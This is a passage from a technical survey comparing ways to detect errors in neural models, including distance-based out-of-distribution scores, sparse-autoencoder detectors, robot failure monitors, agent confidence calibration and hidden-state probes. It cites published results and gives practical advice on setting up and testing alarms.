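| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | – |

In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell. This also happened on a version of the test designed to exclude questions the models might have memorised, where misspelling 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and activated about 10% more features. Misspelling only 5% of the words in the original test caused a larger drop in accuracy, so part of the loss on that test may have come from disrupting memorised answers.

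Misspellings therefore increase both errors and the number of active features. But Suresh and colleagues do not test whether, among equally misspelled questions, the model makes more errors on those with more active features.

An alarm that detects misspelled questions perfectly can still be poor at detecting wrong answers. Suppose GPT-4o mini answers 100 clean questions and 100 with 75% of their words misspelled. Given its accuracy on each kind, it would get about 18 of the clean questions and 31 of the misspelled ones wrong. The alarm flags all 100 misspelled questions, so it catches those 31 errors but also rejects 69 correct answers, and it misses the 18 errors on clean questions. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting misspellings but only 0.59 for detecting errors.

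The misspellings barely changed the length of the text, so the experiment doesn't show how the score behaves on longer inputs. The number of different features would probably rise with length anyway, because longer stories mention more things. An alarm based on that count could flag long stories that the model handles well.

### Distance from normal activations

An older approach measures how far an input's activations are from those of normal inputs. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

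D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Being 5 units from the average adds 25 to D² in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 10.

Suresh and colleagues compared this distance with their energy score and with entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. The table lists each measure's AUROC for separating clean stories from misspelled ones.

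| Signal | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 20% of words were misspelled, the energy score's correlation with each of the other two signals was below 0.09 in absolute value, so it largely differed from them in which stories it marked as strange.

Unusual inputs also do not always lie farther from normal ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised how a language model's activations change from layer to layer with nine numbers, then measured each text's distance from a set of normal texts. For hate speech among ordinary tweets, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to be closer to the normal set than ordinary tweets were. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers,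 so they did contain information that helps distinguish the two groups.

The reason is that a group's average squared distance has two parts:

average D² = (distance of the group's centre)² + (spread within the group)

Suppose normal texts are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, so their average squared distance from zero is 4. An unusual group centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average squared distance from zero of only 1.25, because its members vary less. Saghir found this pattern for hate speech, toxic chat messages and ironic tweets. Spam text messages were farther away on average than normal ones, as expected.

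Saghir adapted a published score, D²HScore, to detect spam, but it mostly detected message length. Its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only spam and normal messages of similar length. His own distance score still had an AUROC of 0.848 in that comparison. Matching by length kept only 30% of the messages, so the matched results describe only the lengths that both groups share.

### Sparse autoencoders and unusual images

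Two other detectors apply sparse autoencoders to image classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's features at several layers with the average features of the class the network predicts. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines how an image's activity is divided among the features that are usually strongest for the predicted class. Unusual images tend to activate these features too, but more weakly and evenly than real members of the class do.

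Each paper averages its results over a different collection of images. The table averages over the five test sets they have in common, on which they all use the same type of classifier. The last column gives the share of unusual images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary images pass. Karmacharya and colleagues measured the two distance methods.

| Detector | AUROC | Unusual images that pass |
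|---|---|---|
| Karmacharya and colleagues | 0.889 | 39% |
| Oh and colleagues | 0.873 | 41% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 | 45% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.837 | 48% |

The sparse autoencoders improve only modestly on plain distances. On the hardest of the five sets, both new detectors failed to flag more than 80% of unusual images. Karmacharya and colleagues found that the most useful layer depended on the kind of image. Textures and distorted pictures stood out in earlier layers, so a monitor that uses only the last layer would miss some of the evidence.

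*MahaVar* (2026) extends the Mahalanobis distance with a term for how much an image's distance varies between classes. It outperforms earlier Mahalanobis-based detectors on three image benchmarks.

A 2025 critique by Li and colleagues suggests that such detectors are limited. Only a few of a network's features separate unusual inputs from normal ones, and identifying those features usually requires examples of the unusual inputs.

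### Detectors tested on real failures

Robots provide a more direct test, because each run either completes its task or fails. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitored two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their first signal is the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's activations from those produced by the training data. The second is inconsistency between successive plans. The model plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the new plan repeatedly differs from the unused part of the old one, the run is probably failing.

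The distance signal was better at detecting failures in which a robot repeated an action endlessly or fell back on default movements, while plan disagreement was better at detecting jerky movement. Seligmann and colleagues point out that both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

They measured detection by precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds that catch different shares of the failures. Across six real tasks and two models, the distance alone scored between 0.58 and 1.00. These scores depend on how often the robots failed, since random alarms have a precision equal to the failure rate. The same detector would have lower precision on a robot that rarely fails.

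The table shows what each test establishes.

| Signal | What the test separated | Were longer or larger inputs the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Step length in Othello-GPT | Inserted illegal moves from legal moves | No |
| Energy score | Misspelled text from clean text | No |
| Saghir's distance | Categories such as hate speech from ordinary text | No, but he controlled for length |
| Sparse features of images | Unusual images from ordinary images | No |
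| Distance and plan disagreement in robots | Failed runs from successful runs | No |

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a system on ordinary and unusual inputs together, because a user will encounter both and needs to know which answers to trust.

### Setting up and testing an alarm

1. **Choose the error to catch.** For Othello-GPT, an illegal move and a wrong internal board are different targets, because a wrong board can still produce a legal move. The definition can change the result. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* finds that how well probes handle new data depends heavily on how one measures correctness. Also decide whether the alarm has to fire in time to block a move or can come afterwards.

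2. **Collect natural errors.** Othello-GPT makes this cheap. At 115 games with an illegal move per 1,000, about 1,740 games would supply 200 first errors. If the alarm caught about two thirds of them, the margin of error would be roughly 7 percentage points either way. Record how the model chose its moves, because sampling and always taking the top choice give very different error rates. Inserted errors are still useful for developing a detector, but report their results separately.

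3. **Hold out whole kinds of shift.** A random split puts the same kinds of input in both training and test data. Instead, leave out all mazes with loops, for example, then repeat the test leaving out a different property. The held-out kind must not influence the choice of features, layer or threshold either. Saghir repeated the selection of features four times, each time without one of the datasets, and tested the result on that dataset. *Legible Failures* also tested its probe on kinds of shift left out of the probe's training. For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* identifies long inputs and conversations with several turns as two difficult cases to include.

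4. **Set the threshold from the false-alarm budget.** Decide how many false alarms people can check, then find the score that normal runs exceed only that often. One false alarm per 20 legal Othello games means one per 1,000 scored moves. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the step-length score would then catch only 1.4% of illegal moves, so this budget calls for a better signal.

Seligmann and colleagues set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which can be applied to whole runs. For example, the highest scores from each of 99 successful runs can be sorted from low to high, with the 95th used as the threshold. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The guarantee doesn't cover runs of a different kind, including longer ones.

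5. **Recheck by input size.** Longer runs give an alarm more chances to fire. If the steps were independent, a threshold that causes a false alarm in 5% of 50-step runs would cause one in 40% of 500-step runs. Measure both the false-alarm rate and the share of errors caught in each size group, and compare errors with correct answers of similar size, as Saghir did with text length.

A monitor may also lack a normal range for larger inputs. The step-length score uses a separate average for each move number, so it would have no average for positions beyond the longest training input. Fitting the monitor on a wider range of sizes can help. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to estimate the range of a language model's numerical forecasts from its activations. A probe trained on inputs of length 10 to 20 gave reasonable ranges outside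 those lengths, though slightly less accurate ones than a probe trained on lengths 3 to 40.

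## Testing confidence and alarms in language models and agents

General language models are harder to test than DT-Net or TaxiGPT because outsiders do not know what they were trained on. If a model fails on a 9×9 maze, the maze may be unlike anything in its training data or just difficult. But language models are easier to test in one respect, because they can write out their reasoning and a program can check a written state without a probe.

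### Mazes, counts and boxes

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues gave four commercial models mazes of 5×5 to 9×9 rooms, 50 of each size. Each maze came in two text formats, a list of connected rooms and a grid of characters with # for walls. The table shows how often a model's path exactly matched the reference solution when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

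| Model | List, 5×5 | List, 7×7 | List, 9×9 | Grid, 5×5 | Grid, 7×7 | Grid, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 80% | 42% | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 60% | 24% | 26% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 40% | 24% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 24% | 8% | 32% | 16% | 12% |

The two formats describe the same maze, so a model that built the same internal map from either should score about the same on both. Three of the four models scored far higher with the list.

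The drop with size is harder to interpret because larger mazes have more loops, and a loop can create a second route of the same length, which exact matching would count as wrong. The mazes came from the generator that Knutson and colleagues used, with p = 0.2 at every size, so a 5×5 maze has about 3 loops on average and a 9×9 maze about 13.

The same study also trained a smaller model, T5, on mazes of a known size, which helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. When trained and tested on the same size, T5 solved 81% of 5×5 mazes and 54% of 9×9 mazes. The version trained on 5×5 mazes solved only 9% of the 9×9 ones. About 27 points of that version's 71-point drop reflect harder mazes, and about 44 reflect the unfamiliar size. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the commercial models.

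The models' most common error in the study was to head straight for the target and ignore the walls. A program could catch this by checking each step of the path against the connections in the prompt. This check would not require data on the models' confidence or activations, which the study did not measure.

Counting errors are harder to spot. For *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants how many times a symbol appeared in lists such as "a, a, a". They lengthened the list until the model could no longer count reliably. Every model reached that point far below the length of text it could accept, although newer models often counted further.

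A model's counts were usually exact up to its limit, but beyond that the answers jumped to round numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from the number it gave. These answers look like ordinary counts, and only 5% of all outputs lacked a valid number. An alarm could flag every multiple of 10, but on lists of random length it would also reject about a tenth of the correct answers.

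Dai and Fan examined the internals of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. Up to that point, a single direction in its activations tracked the count. Beyond it, this linear pattern disappeared, and the model's preference for the correct number over competing numbers shrank and sometimes reversed. The model had therefore lost the count, or at least no longer represented it in that form. A monitor would not have access to the correct number, so it would have to use another signal, such as the gap in probability between the two most probable numbers.

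Dai and Fan conclude that the models do not really follow the counting rule. Their conclusion is supported by the reasoning versions, which often used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. But the prompts include no memory aids, so the results do not show how well a model could count by running code.

Some language models may not keep a running record of the state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) gave models stories in which someone puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time. The model seems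 to gather the relevant facts only when the unfinished sentence names a box. A monitor designed to read the board state that Othello-GPT keeps updated would detect little before then, even when the model was about to answer correctly.

The team also found that the model handles removal by marking the object, regardless of which box it was in. This works as long as each object appears only once, as in the original stories. The team predicted three situations where this method would fail and tested each with 300 stories.

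| What the story does | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two identical objects | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the mark at a single layer brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark causes them. The mark is also present when the model answers correctly, so detecting it would not identify the failures.

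A model can also form a map and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (February 2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long random walk through them. As the walk continued, neighbouring words came to have similar activations. The team measured this with

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² ÷ Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

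where h_i holds the average activations for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours on the grid are also close together inside the model.

The models then received examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 scored only about 40% on the easier rules for a 4×4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. A probe used only during the walk would have missed this loss.

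Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so their problem was working out the map or using it.

All of these scores belong to particular models at particular dates. They should not be read as limits on the models that followed.

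### Why early confidence says little about an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an agent's stated confidence predicts failure. The study used five models with public weights on two sets of difficult web-research questions and one set of expert-level questions. The agent had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every step.

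| Point in the run | Average confidence | Share of runs that succeed | ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| End | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

At both points, the ECE almost equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents must have been overconfident, on average, in nearly every confidence group.

The AUROC differed more between the two points. Halfway through a run, stated confidence distinguished failures from successes only slightly better than guessing, and none of the signals based on token probabilities did better. Combining five signals in a trained classifier did not help. After 90% of a run, every signal's AUROC was still below 0.70.

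Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. The fourth search combined the clues in a new way and led to the right man, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. An alarm set at 60% would have stopped the run when it was about to succeed.

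On BrowseComp, the English set of web-research questions, 87% of runs included at least one detected switch. Up to the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. AUROC also rose late on the expert-level questions, although the team detected switches in only 37% of those runs.

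Halfway through a run, there may be no failure to detect yet, because an agent that has not found the right lead may still succeed. A poor AUROC at that stage does not necessarily mean that the agent has failed without reporting it.

Results on coding tasks give some support to this view. Agents switched approaches less often on these tasks, where a command can change files and make an approach harder to abandon. Halfway through tasks on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

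On research tasks, it works better to wait until the end of a run before acting on low confidence. At the halfway point, an alarm that fires when confidence is below 90% catches 96% of failures, but only 64% of its alarms are correct, barely more than the 62% of all runs that fail. At the end, the same threshold catches 76% of failures, and 88% of its alarms are correct. Restarting after a low final score also gave better accuracy than pausing to reflect whenever confidence dropped during a run, for a similar number of steps.

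The final AUROC of 0.85 comes from comparing runs on different questions, so an agent could get part of that score by being less confident on hard questions, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks and in the model's own answers

*CALIBER* separates these two abilities by asking for confidence twice. Before reasoning, a model can judge only the question. Afterwards, it can also judge its answer. Training therefore compares the first score with the share of several attempts that succeed, and the second with whether this particular attempt is correct. In each case, the model earns a reward of

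1 − (confidence − target)²

The team trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions. The table uses the second confidence score.

| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
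| Mathematics | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence fell roughly to the level of its accuracy, but it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A version trained only to give correct answers had an ECE of 0.609 and an AUROC of 0.503. CALIBER's training therefore improved the average level of confidence much more than the ranking of individual answers. On SimpleQA, both models remained badly overconfident.

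Swapping the two training targets increased the ECE on all three unfamiliar tasks for both models. For the larger model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

The first score depends only on the question, so only the change between the two scores could help distinguish between two answers to the same question. On the unfamiliar tasks, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5.0 points on average when its answer was correct and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small.

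Most chatbots have not had this kind of training, and they are biased towards their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) asked six open-weight models how likely a possible answer to a question was to be correct. Sometimes the answer appeared as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message.

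On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 points for the probability they assigned to the word "true", 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a verbal rating such as "high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

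Presenting the answer as the user's also lowered the ECE. But the team asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four are wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would also lower the ECE. The drop therefore does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added more to the overconfidence than the bias did. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence, instruction tuning raised the ECE by an average of 13 percentage points, while putting the question in chat format added less than 3.

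### What probes add for mathematical reasoning

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked whether a model's activations reveal anything about a failure beyond the fact that the answer is wrong. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the failed attempts, they had the model continue again from many points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times from each point.

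Let V_t be the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer. The best chance from that step onwards is

V*_t = the largest V_s for any step s ≥ t

An attempt becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V*_t is 10% or less. A model can therefore fail in three ways: the problem is beyond it from the start, the attempt becomes unrecoverable partway through, or the attempt stays recoverable to the end but finishes with the wrong answer, which the team calls a near miss.

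They then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model went back to check its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The team had decided in advance to require a gain of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe was using information in the activations, and neither gain was that large.

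The probe responded to more than length and difficulty. Its AUROC was still 0.73 and 0.72 after the team removed the effects of five variables, including length and a difficulty rating. But a difficulty rating cannot fully capture how hard a problem is for a particular model.

The next table shows how often the probe gave a wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
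|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable partway through | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

An alarm based on this probe would miss most of the failures that continuing from the same point cannot fix. A differently trained probe reversed part of this pattern, rating near misses as more likely to be correct than attempts that had become unrecoverable. Both probes use the same activations, so the pattern depends on how the probe is built and is not a fixed property of the model.

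Probes were also little or no better than a simple rule at finding the step where an attempt went wrong. That step usually comes late, so the rule guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the error 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained on the task. None of ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setup and no clear gain under the other. For the larger model, the one kind of probe tested did worse than the rule.

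Noisy labels may partly explain the probe's errors. The recorded step is uncertain because there were so few continuations from each point, and no probe can match a noisy label perfectly. In about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the last step also came from an earlier step. A better probe might still succeed.

### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studies Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. A probe reads activations from all four passes. The study compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. It first appeared in July, and Kirin rewrote it in November with stricter tests.

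In earlier versions, the probe read the reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. On one set of logic questions, Kirin found that 56% of the usable answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been recognising an answer instead of predicting one. In the stricter test, the probe reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excludes answers that reach a conclusion within those tokens. Every excerpt has the same length, so the probe cannot use length as a cue.

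Each question consists of a few facts and rules, and a statement to label as true, false or unknown. The last row of the table gives the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This share can be read like an AUROC.

| Comparison | Without activations | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, token confidence only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Different questions, also using features of the question | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
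| Two answers to the same question | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The activations look very useful in the first row but much less so in the second. The second row uses a new, harder set of 1,164 questions and a baseline that includes simple facts such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The activations alone are no better than this baseline. Adding them to it gives a gain of 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero.

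The third row shows that the probe does more than recognise hard questions. That row is based on 73 pairs, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.83. The probe was right on 71% of all 237 pairs from the second set.

Much of the probe's success may come from detecting which answer reached its conclusion first. The wrong answer did so in 78% of the pairs, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. Using only the text, a simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe.

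The result has not yet carried over to other settings. The probe was right in 53% of same-question pairs on grade-school mathematics problems, and in 57% on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%.

### Is it worth reading the activations?

The best reason to monitor activations is that they can give information before the model answers. Kirin's probe needs 48 tokens, whereas a research agent's stated confidence becomes useful only at the end of a run. Reading activations also takes much less compute than generating several complete answers and checking whether they agree.

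Activations can also reveal information that confidence does not, as TaxiGPT's at-goal feature and the probes in *Legible Failures* did. They also don't depend on a model's self-reports, which can change with who the answer is attributed to.

A model's activations might also help decide what to do after it fails. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on sparse features of the activations from one failed attempt. The classifier had to distinguish problems the model couldn't solve from problems where the attempt had gone wrong partway through, for which starting again can help. Its AUROC was higher than that of the best method without activations by 0.055 for the larger model, just above the team's required margin, and by 0.049 for the smaller model, just below it.

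The main objection to these probes is that simpler methods often do as well. A text classifier matched Kirin's probe on the same-question pairs, and a rule based on length did as well as or better than the individual probes that searched for the failed step. When Kirin had four finished answers to each question, the early probe added no measurable gain over a baseline that included how well those answers agreed. For a maze path, checking whether it crosses a wall is simpler than using a probe or comparing answers.

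Probes are also harder to maintain than a check on the text because, as earlier examples showed, they can fail when the wording or the task changes. They require access to the model's activations, too. Lepori and colleagues did not have this access for the commercial models they tested, so they asked the models to describe the grid instead.

On this evidence, a developer should start with text checks and final confidence, and add a probe only if it improves on them. The improvement should appear both when comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question and on inputs longer than those used to train the probe. Collecting such pairs of answers takes many questions, because for most questions the answers are all correct or all incorrect. Only 130 of Kirin's 1,164 logic questions and 93 of 2,000 mathematics problems gave usable pairs.
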